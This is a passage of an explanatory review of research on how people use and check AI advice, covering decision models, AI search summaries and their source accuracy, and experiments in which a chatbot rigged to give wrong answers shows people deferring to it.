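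Chen and colleagues proved that when there are only two possible states of the world, no advice can lower average decision quality, whatever actions are available. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether a patient has an infection, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Tests take effort, so she runs them only while her estimate of the probability of infection is between 20 and 80 per cent. If she starts at 50 per cent, she stops at 20 or 80 and is right 80 per cent of the time. If advice first moves her estimate to 35 or 65 per cent, she still tests until she reaches 20 or 80, so she is right just as often with less work. If advice moves it to 10 or 90 per cent, she runs no tests and is right 90 per cent of the time. Advice stops her from testing only when it makes her at least as sure as her own tests would have.

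With three states, advice can settle one question and leave another open, and she may no longer find the open question worth pursuing.

### The treatment example

Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. The patient's condition may be low-risk (probability 0.3), unsuitable for treatment (0.6) or severe (0.1). Treatment has a payoff of 1 if the condition is low-risk, −3 if it is unsuitable and 3 if it is severe. Not treating always has a payoff of 0. Gathering information subtracts 1 from the payoff per unit of entropy.

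If the doctor treated everyone, the average payoff would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × (−3) + 0.1 × 3 = −1.2, so without further information she would treat nobody. But investigating is worth her while. Her best investigation costs 0.244 per patient and removes about 27 per cent of her initial uncertainty. She still makes mistakes, and the theory gives the chance that she treats a patient whose payoff from treatment is u:

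chance of treatment = r × e^u / (1 − r + r × e^u)

Here r, the share of all patients she treats, is 0.228. The formula gives 44 per cent for low-risk patients, 1.4 per cent for unsuitable ones and 86 per cent for severe ones.

Then she gets an AI that identifies every severe case without error but cannot tell the other two conditions apart. She treats the patients it flags without investigating. Each unflagged patient has a one-third chance of being low-risk and a two-thirds chance of being unsuitable. Investigating them would only help her find the low-risk patients, who gain just 1 each from treatment. That isn't enough to justify the effort, so she sends every unflagged patient home. The results for 1,000 patients are as follows.

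| Condition | Patients | Treated without AI | Treated with AI | Total payoff without AI | Total payoff with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 300 | 133 | 0 | 133 | 0 |
| Unsuitable | 600 | 9 | 0 | −26 | 0 |
| Severe | 100 | 86 | 100 | 257 | 300 |
| All | 1,000 | 228 | 100 | 364 | 300 |

The AI saves the 14 severe patients the doctor would have missed and the nine she would have harmed. These gains are smaller than the loss to the 133 low-risk patients who no longer get treated, so decision quality falls by 17.6 per cent. Her own result, after subtracting effort, still improves from 120 to 300 because she has stopped investigating altogether. Her patients are worse off on average, even though the advice is perfectly accurate and she responds to it rationally.

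Chen and colleagues call this concentrated shutdown. Whatever the AI answers, the person becomes confident enough to stop looking, even though she would have found something valuable. The doctor used to investigate to find both severe cases and low-risk ones. Once the AI had taken over finding the severe cases, finding the low-risk ones was not enough reason to keep investigating.

Advice can also harm decisions when the person keeps investigating. In attention dilution, advice makes an unimportant possibility likely enough that the person spends effort considering it, which leaves less for telling the important ones apart. In Chen and colleagues' example, a clerk sorts cases into three serious categories and a routine one, earning 30 points for each serious case she labels correctly and 5 for each routine one. Getting information takes so much effort that without AI she never labels a case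 routine, and spends what effort she can on the serious categories. The AI's advice often raises the chance that a case is routine from 62 to 70 per cent. She then labels about 85 per cent of those cases routine and looks much less closely at all of them. Her net value rises, but her decision quality falls by about 0.6 per cent.

Such a loss can't arise in sorting problems where every category matters equally or where there are only three. The three-category rule doesn't apply to the treatment example because treatment is the right action in two different states. Both examples are constructed. They prove that rational people can decide worse with good advice, but they don't show how often this happens. The dilution loss is also so small that it would be hard to detect in an experiment.

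More informative advice can lead to worse decisions. Chen and colleagues show that if some advice lowers decision quality in a given situation, there is a way to make advice steadily more informative so that quality first falls and then rises. This is because partial information can be enough to stop someone from looking further before it is good enough to replace what they would have found. Making advice easier to understand can lower decision quality for the same reason.

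Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, still gives a reason to prefer simple advice. Using a probability properly takes effort. If a false alarm costs $10 and a missed problem $90, a person should act whenever the chance of a problem is at least 10/(10 + 90), or 10 per cent, but someone under pressure may not work that out. A plain recommendation that already accounts for these costs may serve them better, provided someone has told the AI what the costs are. Chen and colleagues would add that whoever designs the recommendation should measure how much it discourages further investigation.

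### If users don't know how accurate the AI is

The most important assumption in all these calculations is that people know how often the AI is wrong on the kind of question they are asking. A chatbot that gets most shops' opening hours right may still do poorly on public holiday hours.

Suppose the man with the shop hours believes the error rate is 5 per cent when it is really 20. He doesn't check, and pays $4.00 per answer on average instead of $2.30. If he believes it is 20 per cent when it is really 5, he checks needlessly and pays $1.70 instead of $1.00. Trusting the chatbot too much therefore costs him more than trusting it too little. Too much trust also does more harm in Lijo's model. A worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses 33.5 minutes per draft on average, provided the true error rate is above 8.5 per cent. One who thinks they are ten times more common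 than they are loses about seven minutes. The worker who trusts too much also appears more productive, because she finishes each draft about 12 minutes sooner and the time lost to her errors comes later.

Lijo tested this prediction on an AI model that reviewed another model's financial summaries, 30 per cent of which were wrong. The reviewer let no errors through when the prompt gave the true rate, but when the prompt gave a rate of 3 per cent, wrong figures remained in 22.5 per cent of the summaries. The prompt also stated the costs of checking and of errors, so this is little evidence about people, who seldom have either figure.

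The guarantee for two states also fails when people overestimate the AI's accuracy. If the doctor who was right 80 per cent of the time by herself believes an AI is 90 per cent accurate, she stops investigating and follows it. If the AI is actually right only 60 per cent of the time, her accuracy falls to 60 per cent. In the model of Huang and colleagues, workers who overestimate the AI also hand over more tasks than they should, which adds to the harm from employers bearing most of the loss. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether people learn an AI's accuracy from experience.

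It is hard to tell from results alone whether someone has misjudged an AI or sensibly decided not to check it. Lijo reanalyses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that the researchers knew GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5 per cent were right. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60 per cent were right. The time saved was worth it only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have seen little reason to check answers in an experiment where mistakes had few consequences. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the stakes or tell participants how often the AI is wrong.

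## Search pages with AI summaries: how often people open the sources

Since 2024, Google has shown AI Overviews, short AI-written summaries, at the top of many search pages. The summaries link to web pages that are supposed to support them. Anyone who doubts a summary can open a link, and browsing records show how often people do.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 US adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. In April, Pew repeated every search to see which ones produced an AI summary, and 18 per cent did. It then checked where each person had gone after the search page.

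| What people did next | Pages with a summary | Pages without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went elsewhere | about 65% | about 69% |

Only the 1 per cent figure is directly about checking. Without a summary, people click on results mainly to find an answer, and a summary often gives them one. The difference between 15 and 8 per cent suggests that people visit fewer websites when there is a summary, but the visits they skip may not have been to check anything.

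The figures are also approximate. The researchers collected only the first three sources in each summary, so they would have misclassified a click on a fourth. They counted a click on an ordinary result only if it was the person's next step and the link still appeared when they repeated the search weeks later. They treated a session as over when someone left the browser for five seconds, even if that person had only switched to another program to answer a message.

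### Whether summaries cause the drop in clicks

The main objection to Pew's comparison is that searches with summaries differ from searches without them. Only 8 per cent of one- or two-word searches produced a summary, against 53 per cent of those with ten words or more. Someone who types "facebook" wants a website and will click on it, while someone who types "how many teaspoons are in a tablespoon" may find the answer in the ordinary results without opening any. Click rates could therefore differ between the two groups of searches even if Google had never introduced summaries.

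Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tried to account for this with a regression on the same records. They controlled for the length of the search, whether it began with a question word, whether it contained a noun and a verb, and how often each person tended to click. With these held constant, a summary roughly halved the odds of a click (the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click). That would lower a 15 per cent chance to about 8 per cent, so the wording of the searches explains little of the original difference.

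In the model, the odds that someone ended the session after a search that wasn't a question were about 61 per cent higher with a summary than without one. For searches that began with a question word, the odds were only 18 to 31 per cent higher. The gap in clicks also narrowed as searches got longer. Summaries appear most often for long searches and questions.

The wording of a search is a poor guide to what the person wants. "How old is Tom Hanks" and "how do I contest a will" are much the same in the model, though only the first can be answered in a single line. Chapekis and colleagues make no claim about cause and effect.

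Google rejected Pew's findings, blaming a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset" in a statement printed in Search Engine Roundtable's *Pew* (2025). The company also said it had seen no significant drop in total traffic to websites. That could be true even if people click less on pages with summaries, provided they search more. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that people were happier with search and using it more than ever. She added in an interview, covered in Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, that summaries mostly remove "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, picks up a quick fact and leaves.

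A randomised experiment has since tested these claims. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 US desktop users install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google's usual pages. Over 95 per cent of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one.

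The trade site PPC Land reports the results from the paper's June 2026 revision. When Google had a summary for a search, people who could see it clicked through to outside websites 0.37 times per search, compared with 0.62 times for people whose extension hid it. People clicked through to no outside website on 73 per cent of these searches when the summary was visible and 54 per cent when it was hidden. When Google had no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as would be expected if the summaries caused the difference. The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the very top of the page.

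The summaries reduced clicks by about 40 per cent in this sample. People in the experiment clicked much more often overall than those in Pew's panel, perhaps partly because the extension recorded every click directly.

The experiment also gives little support to Google's account. If summaries mostly removed quick visits, people who couldn't see them should have made more of those visits. But their visits were no shorter on average, and they were no more likely to leave within ten seconds. People who saw the summaries did not search significantly more often, although two weeks may be too short to show a gradual change in habits. Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google at about 4 out of 5, but people can be satisfied with wrong answers, and Agarwal and Sen did not measure whether the answers people ended up with were correct.

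### How well the summaries match their sources

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery tested how often a careful reader would find a problem by opening the sources. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 summaries. An AI model split these into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the text of the cited pages. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

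The sources supported 89 per cent of the claims and did not support the other 11 per cent. They contradicted 2.7 per cent of all claims. For example, one summary included the claim that the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon, but its sources described a flyby. For 1.4 per cent of claims the sources disagreed with each other, and for 7 per cent the researchers found nothing on the point in any source. On average, there were about 1.4 unsupported claims per summary, and about one contradicted claim for every three summaries.

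An unsupported claim can still be true. The researchers also left out social media pages, including YouTube and Facebook, which are among the sites Google cites most, so some claims they counted as missing may have been supported there. However, a claim that accurately repeated a mistaken web page counted as supported. About half of the searches were about sport and only 278 were about health, so the audit is weak evidence about the topics where errors could do the most harm.

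The websites cited in the summaries had higher credibility ratings than the ordinary results on the same pages, but Xu and colleagues found that a source's credibility had little to do with whether the summary reported it accurately. People who skip checking a claim because the summary cites a respected newspaper may therefore be misled.

About 11 per cent of claims are unsupported and people open a source in only 1 per cent of visits, but these figures don't show that almost every error misleads a reader. The average summary contains about 13 claims, and a reader may need only one of them. Many of the errors also do very little harm. If a summary is wrong about when an awards show will finish, checking is probably more trouble than the mistake would cause. Checking matters far more when people search for the dose of a medicine or a legal deadline, but neither Pew nor Xu and colleagues report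 how often people open the sources in such cases.

### Sources in chatbot answers

People seem to open outside pages even less when a chatbot replaces the search page. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search. Across all their searches, these participants averaged 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for people with ordinary Google pages. This comparison is rough because many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or found a way to avoid using AI Mode.

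Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems and gave them no instructions about the sources. Even with ChatGPT, whose sources they used most, the students hovered over only about 22 per cent of the sources and clicked on about 12 per cent. They still rated most of the systems above 4 out of 5 for satisfaction.

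How low these rates are depends on whether they are shares of all sources or shares of answers. ChatGPT gave about 9.5 sources per answer in the same study, so if the 12 per cent is a share of sources, the students opened about one per answer, which might be a reasonable spot check. If it is a share of answers, they opened a source for only about one answer in eight. The study had only 12 students, so either figure is weak evidence about people in general.

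### A chatbot and web search together

People could compensate for a chatbot's unreliable answers by also using a search engine. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people access to both. Each participant answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot's answer was on the screen from the start, and a button beneath it opened a Google search for the question. For each person, the researchers randomly chose three questions on which the chatbot would be wrong. A browser extension recorded the pages participants visited.

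Participants relied heavily on the chatbot despite having web search. Their odds of choosing the right answer were almost eight times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. Yet many did check, and 82 people visited web pages other than AI tools for all six questions. Another 63 visited no such pages at all.

Participants were no more likely to visit other pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. People who trusted chatbots more visited fewer outside pages. This may be because trust discourages checking, but the researchers measured trust after the questions, so some participants may have lost trust because they had checked and found errors.

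People who visited more web pages did not answer more accurately either. This may be partly because the researchers had picked the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. For the mirror question, the right answer was bottlenose dolphins, which passed the test in 2001. The chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, which passed in 2006 and became more famous for it. Anyone who looked this up could easily find a page with the chatbot's answer.

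Participants who often consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting other tools as a way to check answers. However, participants were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted other AI tools more than they usually did. The advantage may therefore come from the sort of person who uses several tools rather than from the extra checking.

**Warm tone.** About half of the participants used a chatbot that began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered further help. The others got the same answers in a neutral style. The warm version roughly doubled people's odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, without changing how often they checked. The estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the results don't really support Yazan and colleagues' conclusion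 that warmth matters most when the chatbot is wrong. Across all six questions, the effect was smaller and also not statistically significant.

**Chatbot literacy.** Participants reported how well they understood seven AI and chatbot terms. Those who reported understanding more did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they checked no more often. They may have been better at judging what they found. But participants who felt familiar with the subject of a question agreed more often with the chatbot's wrong answers.

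### What people say about checking

At the end of the experiment, participants explained in their own words how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Most of them, 115 people, said they checked only some answers, often the ones that sounded wrong. Another 33 said they always checked, and 51 didn't mention checking.

In the browser records, however, 82 people visited ordinary web pages for every question, 63 never did, and only 54 varied from question to question. So at least 61 of the 115 people who described themselves as selective must have visited such pages either every time or never. Some of them may have been selective in other ways, such as in when they asked the chatbot a follow-up question.

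At least 49 of the people who visited web pages for every question did not say that they always checked, so exaggeration alone does not explain the mismatch between what people said and what they did. An open question about trust differs from a survey question about how often people check, but the mismatch is a reason to be careful with answers to both. People may remember the times an answer made them suspicious better than their routine searches.

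### Why a missing click is weak evidence of misplaced trust

Search companies have long known that people often leave a results page satisfied without clicking on anything, which they call good abandonment. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents a measure for distinguishing these searches from failed ones. For searches without a click, its balanced accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Even with a search company's detailed records of its own users, the measure did only this well, so outside researchers can infer very little from the absence of a click.

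People may also skip the sources because they already half knew the answer, saw that the results below the summary agree with it, or don't plan to act on the answer. People who skip the sources for these reasons aren't trusting the summary too much.

People can also check an answer without opening the sources it cites. Participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues opened many web pages, but only 1 per cent of those pages came from links the chatbot provided. They mostly ran their own searches, so counting clicks on the chatbot's links would have missed nearly all of their checking.

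## Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Answers to reasoning puzzles are easier to check than factual claims, because the puzzles contain all the necessary information and a few seconds of arithmetic will expose a wrong answer. Someone who doubts a chatbot's claim about elephants and mirrors has to look it up, and may find a web page with the same mistake. Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, used such puzzles in their three experiments on cognitive surrender. The experiments involved 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, each one person's attempt at one puzzle. Shaw and Nave preregistered all three experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

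### The puzzles and the rigged chatbot

The puzzles were adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes Frederick and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that almost everyone first thinks of 10 cents and that many people stop there. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

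Each participant answered seven puzzles of this kind, reworded so that people who knew the originals would be less likely to recognise them. Participants with AI access had a ChatGPT window (GPT-4o) next to the puzzle. They could use it as much or as little as they liked, and typed in the final answer themselves.

Instructions hidden from participants randomly determined for each puzzle whether the chatbot would give the right answer or the tempting wrong one (10 cents in the bat-and-ball question). Either way, it sounded confident and added a short explanation. It behaved normally on any other subject.

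### Study 1: with and without the chatbot

In the first experiment, Shaw and Nave randomly assigned 359 people in a university laboratory to work alone (121 people) or with access to the chatbot (238 people). Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, whether it was set to be right (54.4 per cent) or wrong (52.8 per cent). When they consulted it, they followed right advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time.

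| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 31.5% |

The last two rows include puzzles on which people never opened the chat. The chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.3 points when it was wrong.

The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people who had it still got about 51 per cent of answers right, compared with 46 per cent for people who didn't. If they had kept using it the same way, they would have done better without it only if it was wrong on more than about 64 per cent of puzzles. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so right advice could help more often than wrong advice could hurt.

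### Why 79.8 per cent overstates the harm

The chatbot in the experiments did not mislead people four times out of five. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* can easily give that impression, because it summed up the experiments as people "accepting incorrect AI answers 80% of the time".

Participants answered each puzzle only once, so "following" the chatbot means giving the same answer it gave. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the intuitive one. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Shaw explains that people working alone get about half of these puzzles right and otherwise generally give the intuitive wrong answer. Someone who saw the chatbot give 10 cents as the answer, but would have answered 10 cents anyway, therefore counts as having followed wrong advice.

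People lost 14.3 points when the chatbot was wrong, but they opened the chat on only 52.8 per cent of those puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect on the rest, the loss on the puzzles where they opened it was 14.3/0.528, or about 27 points, which is a better estimate of the harm.

The figures for right advice support that assumption. People opened the chat on 54.4 per cent of those puzzles and got 92.7 per cent of them right by following it, which accounts for 50.4 points of their 71.0 per cent score. The other 20.6 points must come from the 45.6 per cent of puzzles on which they didn't open it. They therefore got about 45 per cent of those right, almost exactly the score of people who had no chatbot. The second experiment also supports the assumption, because people who used the chat once or never did not differ detectably from the unaided baseline.

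So of every 100 puzzles on which someone consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, roughly 54 would have ended in a mistake anyway, and the chatbot caused mistakes on another 27. People solved only the remaining 19 or so. Those 27 mistakes are far fewer than 80 in 100, but the effect is still serious, because people would otherwise have solved more than twice as many of these puzzles.

### Confidence

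At the end of Study 1, participants rated their overall confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. People with the chatbot averaged 77.0, and people without it averaged 65.3. Nave told The Capitol Forum that this higher confidence is the second sign of surrender, because people with a wrong chatbot are less accurate than they would have been alone but surer of themselves.

Some of the extra confidence was warranted, because people with the chatbot got about five percentage points more of their answers right. If the confidence ratings are read as estimates of the percentage answered correctly, people were overconfident by about 20 points without the chatbot and 26 with it. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident than those who got fewer.

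Participants in the third experiment rated their confidence after every puzzle. Their ratings averaged 82.2 when the chatbot was available and 77.5 when it wasn't. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to their confidence. Still, each extra ten points of confidence was associated with about 22 per cent higher odds that their answer was right.

### Study 2: thirty seconds per puzzle

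The second experiment had 485 participants, some in the laboratory and some online. Nearly half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle, and the rest had as long as they wanted. Everyone had the chatbot for every puzzle except one, which was randomly placed and served as the baseline. On that puzzle, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent.

Shaw and Nave had expected people under a time limit to rely on the chatbot more, but they didn't consult it more often. They used it on 49.9 per cent of puzzles with the limit and 53.9 per cent without. In data pooled from all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong rejected its answer and solved the puzzle in nearly a fifth of cases if they had neither a time limit nor a bonus, but in only 6.2 per cent under the time limit.

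Shaw and Nave also conclude that a chatbot lessens the effect of time pressure when it is right. On puzzles where the chatbot was right, people who used it at least twice scored 80.0 per cent without the time limit and 71.3 per cent with it, a drop of about nine points. Scores for people who used it once or never fell by more than 17 points, from 51.5 to 34.0 per cent.

However, these people chose how much to use the chatbot, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Comparing everyone who had access, whether or not they used it, avoids this problem. In the pooled data, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both when people had access to a chatbot that gave right answers and when they had no chatbot. Access to the chatbot therefore raised scores about as much with the limit as without it.

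### Study 3: a bonus and immediate feedback

In the third experiment, 450 people took part online. Some earned 20 cents for each right answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and found out straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The others got neither the bonus nor the feedback. As in Study 2, everyone did one puzzle without the chatbot.

With the bonus and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot overrode wrong answers 42.3 per cent of the time, up from 20.0 per cent. They also followed right answers slightly more often, at 92.2 per cent, up from 87.6 per cent.

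| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The table shows no sign that wrong advice did less harm when people overrode it more often. People scored 11.7 points lower with a wrong chatbot than with none when they had no bonus or feedback, and 18.7 points lower when they had both. The difference could easily be chance, because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot. The bonus and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, so they rejected more wrong answers. But they also got more puzzles right without the chatbot, so wrong advice could lower their scores further.

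A chatbot that was wrong half the time did not help these more motivated people, who got 63.3 per cent of puzzles right with it and 64.2 per cent without it.

It isn't clear whether the money or the feedback had more effect, because everyone who got one also got the other. The money was not much of a reason to check. If someone expects the chatbot to be wrong on one puzzle in ten, checking its answer earns at most 2 cents on average and a slightly better chance in the lottery. The feedback showed people that answers they had copied could be wrong. People in the other group could find this out only by checking.

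### Could people tell right answers from wrong ones?

The measure d′ compares how readily people override wrong advice and right advice, so it shows whether they became more discerning or just warier. The table gives d′ calculated from the override rates that Shaw and Nave report. It leaves out the group with 30 seconds per puzzle because some of them probably ran out of time before typing an answer, which would look like overriding the chatbot.

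| Group | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with chatbot | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |

If right and wrong answers were equally common and people had no bias towards accepting or rejecting them, a d′ of 0.31 would mean judging about 56 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. A d′ of 0.62 would mean about 62 per cent, and 1.22 about 73 per cent.

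People in Study 1 and people without the bonus in Study 3 both overrode wrong advice 20 per cent of the time, so a measure of over-reliance alone would not distinguish them. But the Study 3 group overrode right advice more often, so its d′ is half as large. Shaw and Nave found no statistically significant difference between the rates at which this group overrode wrong and right advice.

With the bonus and feedback, people were much better at telling the chatbot's wrong advice from its right advice (d′ roughly quadrupled) and only slightly less reluctant to override it (c fell a little). They overrode right advice less often than people without the bonus and feedback, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything the chatbot told them.

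These figures are approximate because they pool people and puzzles that may differ a lot. When some people override the chatbot far more readily than others, pooling usually makes d′ look smaller than it is for a typical person. The figures also cover only the puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot. The bonus and feedback may have raised d′ without making people examine the chatbot's reasoning more closely, because people in that group solved many more of the puzzles themselves.

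### Who follows wrong advice

After the puzzles, participants answered three questions about how much they trusted AI and five about need for cognition, which is how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Trust was the most consistent predictor of how much people relied on the chatbot. In Study 1, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust (roughly the difference between an average person and someone in the top sixth) had about three and a half times the odds of following wrong advice once they had consulted the chatbot. They also consulted it more often. In Study 2, people with higher trust were again more likely to follow the chatbot's advice.

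The evidence on the other two traits, fluid intelligence and need for cognition, is more mixed. In Study 1, people who scored one standard deviation higher on fluid intelligence had about a quarter of the odds of following wrong advice. In Study 2, fluid intelligence did not predict whether people followed the chatbot, and heavy users scored about the same on the intelligence test as people who rarely used it. People with a higher need for cognition used the chatbot less in Study 1, but once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at resisting its advice. In the data from all three experiments, people who scored higher on either trait had a smaller gap between their accuracy with right advice and their accuracy with wrong advice, though the effect of need for cognition was small.

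These findings don't show that trust causes people to accept errors. Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so those who had caught the chatbot making a mistake may have rated it lower as a result. Fluid intelligence may also help people catch errors for reasons that have little to do with their attitudes to AI, since people who are good at puzzles will spot more wrong answers from any source.

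### A third system of thinking, or ordinary advice-taking?

Shaw and Nave built the experiments to test Tri-System Theory, which extends the idea, popularised by Kahneman, that people think in two ways. System 1 is fast and gives the intuitive answer that the ball costs 10 cents. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and corrects the mistake if something prompts the person to think again. The theory adds AI as System 3, a kind of reasoning that takes place outside the brain but can feed into a person's thinking or replace it.

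The theory describes several routes from a question to an answer, including cognitive offloading, in which the person keeps reasoning, and cognitive surrender. A more extreme route is autopilot, in which a person passes the question straight to the AI without thinking about it. Shaw and Nave argue that a fluent, confident answer from an AI removes the doubt that would normally trigger System 2, and that this makes AI more than a tool.

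There is some evidence that the AI matters a great deal, since whether the chatbot was right affected people's accuracy much more than either the time limit or the bonus and feedback did. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* gives another reason to treat AI as something new. Calculators and search engines made mathematical work faster without the loss of retained knowledge that the paper reports for generative AI. The paper attributes this difference to the older tools leaving the reasoning to the student.

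That argument shows that the share of a problem people hand over matters, but not that handing reasoning to an AI involves a new kind of thinking, because a student who copies from a classmate hands over the reasoning too.

Shimabukuro (2026), in a critique written with help from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, objects that Shaw and Nave never identify a prediction that sets their theory apart from automation bias. This is a fair objection to the main result, because anyone who gives any weight to advice will do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong, whether it comes from a chatbot, a friend or a printed answer sheet. The experiments had no group who got the same answers from another source, so they can't show that AI has a special effect.

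Shaw and Nave intended Study 3 to help distinguish surrender from a simpler habit of trusting a source that seems accurate. They reasoned that if people followed the chatbot because they thought it was accurate, finding out about its mistakes should make them defer to it less. Deference did fall sharply, and overrides of wrong advice more than doubled. Shaw and Nave emphasise that people still followed most of the wrong answers. But each person had the chatbot for only six puzzles, and it was wrong on about three of them. Someone who consulted it half the time would have got only one or two wrong answers from it in the whole session, too few to learn much from.

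**How surrender is counted.** The theory's labels also fit the data loosely. When people consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted giving that answer as surrender and giving the right answer instead as offloading. By this count, 73.2 per cent of cases were surrender and 19.7 per cent were offloading. In the other 7.1 per cent, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Yet someone who ignores the chatbot's answer and solves the puzzle alone counts as offloading despite having offloaded nothing, and someone who studies its explanation but misses the flaw counts as having surrendered.

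**Whether it was foolish to defer.** Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be rational, and Nave told The Capitol Forum that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". But people have to decide whether to defer before they know if it is right. Suppose someone usually solves half of such puzzles and believes the chatbot solves nine in ten. If the two disagree and one of them is right, she should expect it to be the chatbot nine times out of ten. Participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had set the chatbot to answer wrongly half the time.

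The best reason to think that participants deferred too readily is that checking took so little effort: they only had to add 10 cents to $1.10. But people without the chatbot also got more than half of the puzzles wrong, mostly by giving their own first thought without checking it, which would have been just as easy. And in Study 1, where participants followed 79.8 per cent of the wrong advice, they earned no bonus for being right.

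Some psychologists doubt that there are two systems. *Old Wine in a New Bottle* describes the argument that intuition and deliberation follow the same rules. It also describes a brain-imaging study in which intuitive and deliberate judgements of facial expressions engaged shared networks. If that argument is right, a third system extends a division that may not exist. Researchers who want to add AI to the scheme disagree about where it belongs. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Expand the Human Mind* reports that the psychologist Giuseppe Riva and his colleagues propose calling it System 0, arguing that it gives people a simplified version of the world on which to base their decisions.

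This theoretical dispute has little effect on the measurements. In every experiment, people whose chatbot was wrong did worse than people without a chatbot, and the result held in a small additional online sample of 81 people. But no other team appears to have published a direct replication.

It is also uncertain how far the results extend beyond these puzzles. The puzzles have unusually tempting wrong answers, and Shaw and Nave call for tests with other kinds of reasoning and with people who use AI repeatedly. Shimabukuro points out that the puzzles also cannot test the autopilot route, because they are designed to make people think of an answer before they can ask anyone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that Shaw and Nave didn't test whether a chatbot's humanlike manner makes people more likely to accept its answers. The closest follow-up, *AI advice suppresses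 people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), examines whether people with AI advice stop admitting that they don't know an answer. The study used a model that was usually wrong, so that following it could not be mistaken for sensible delegation.

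## Advisers that are usually wrong: saying "I don't know" and learning from feedback

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people got each puzzle right, but not whether they admitted not knowing the answer. Saying "I don't know" is often better than guessing when someone can't check an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, reports five experiments on how access to AI affects whether people admit not knowing.

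### Six questions about films

The 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They typed their answers and could always decline to give one. Some could also get an AI's answer to each question.

The researchers chose details that web pages seldom mention, because a language model trained on web text tends to make up answers about them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time. For example, the character Asenath in *Joseph: King of Dreams* has a pet cat, but when the model was asked about the pet, its answers were a monkey, a falcon or a dove.

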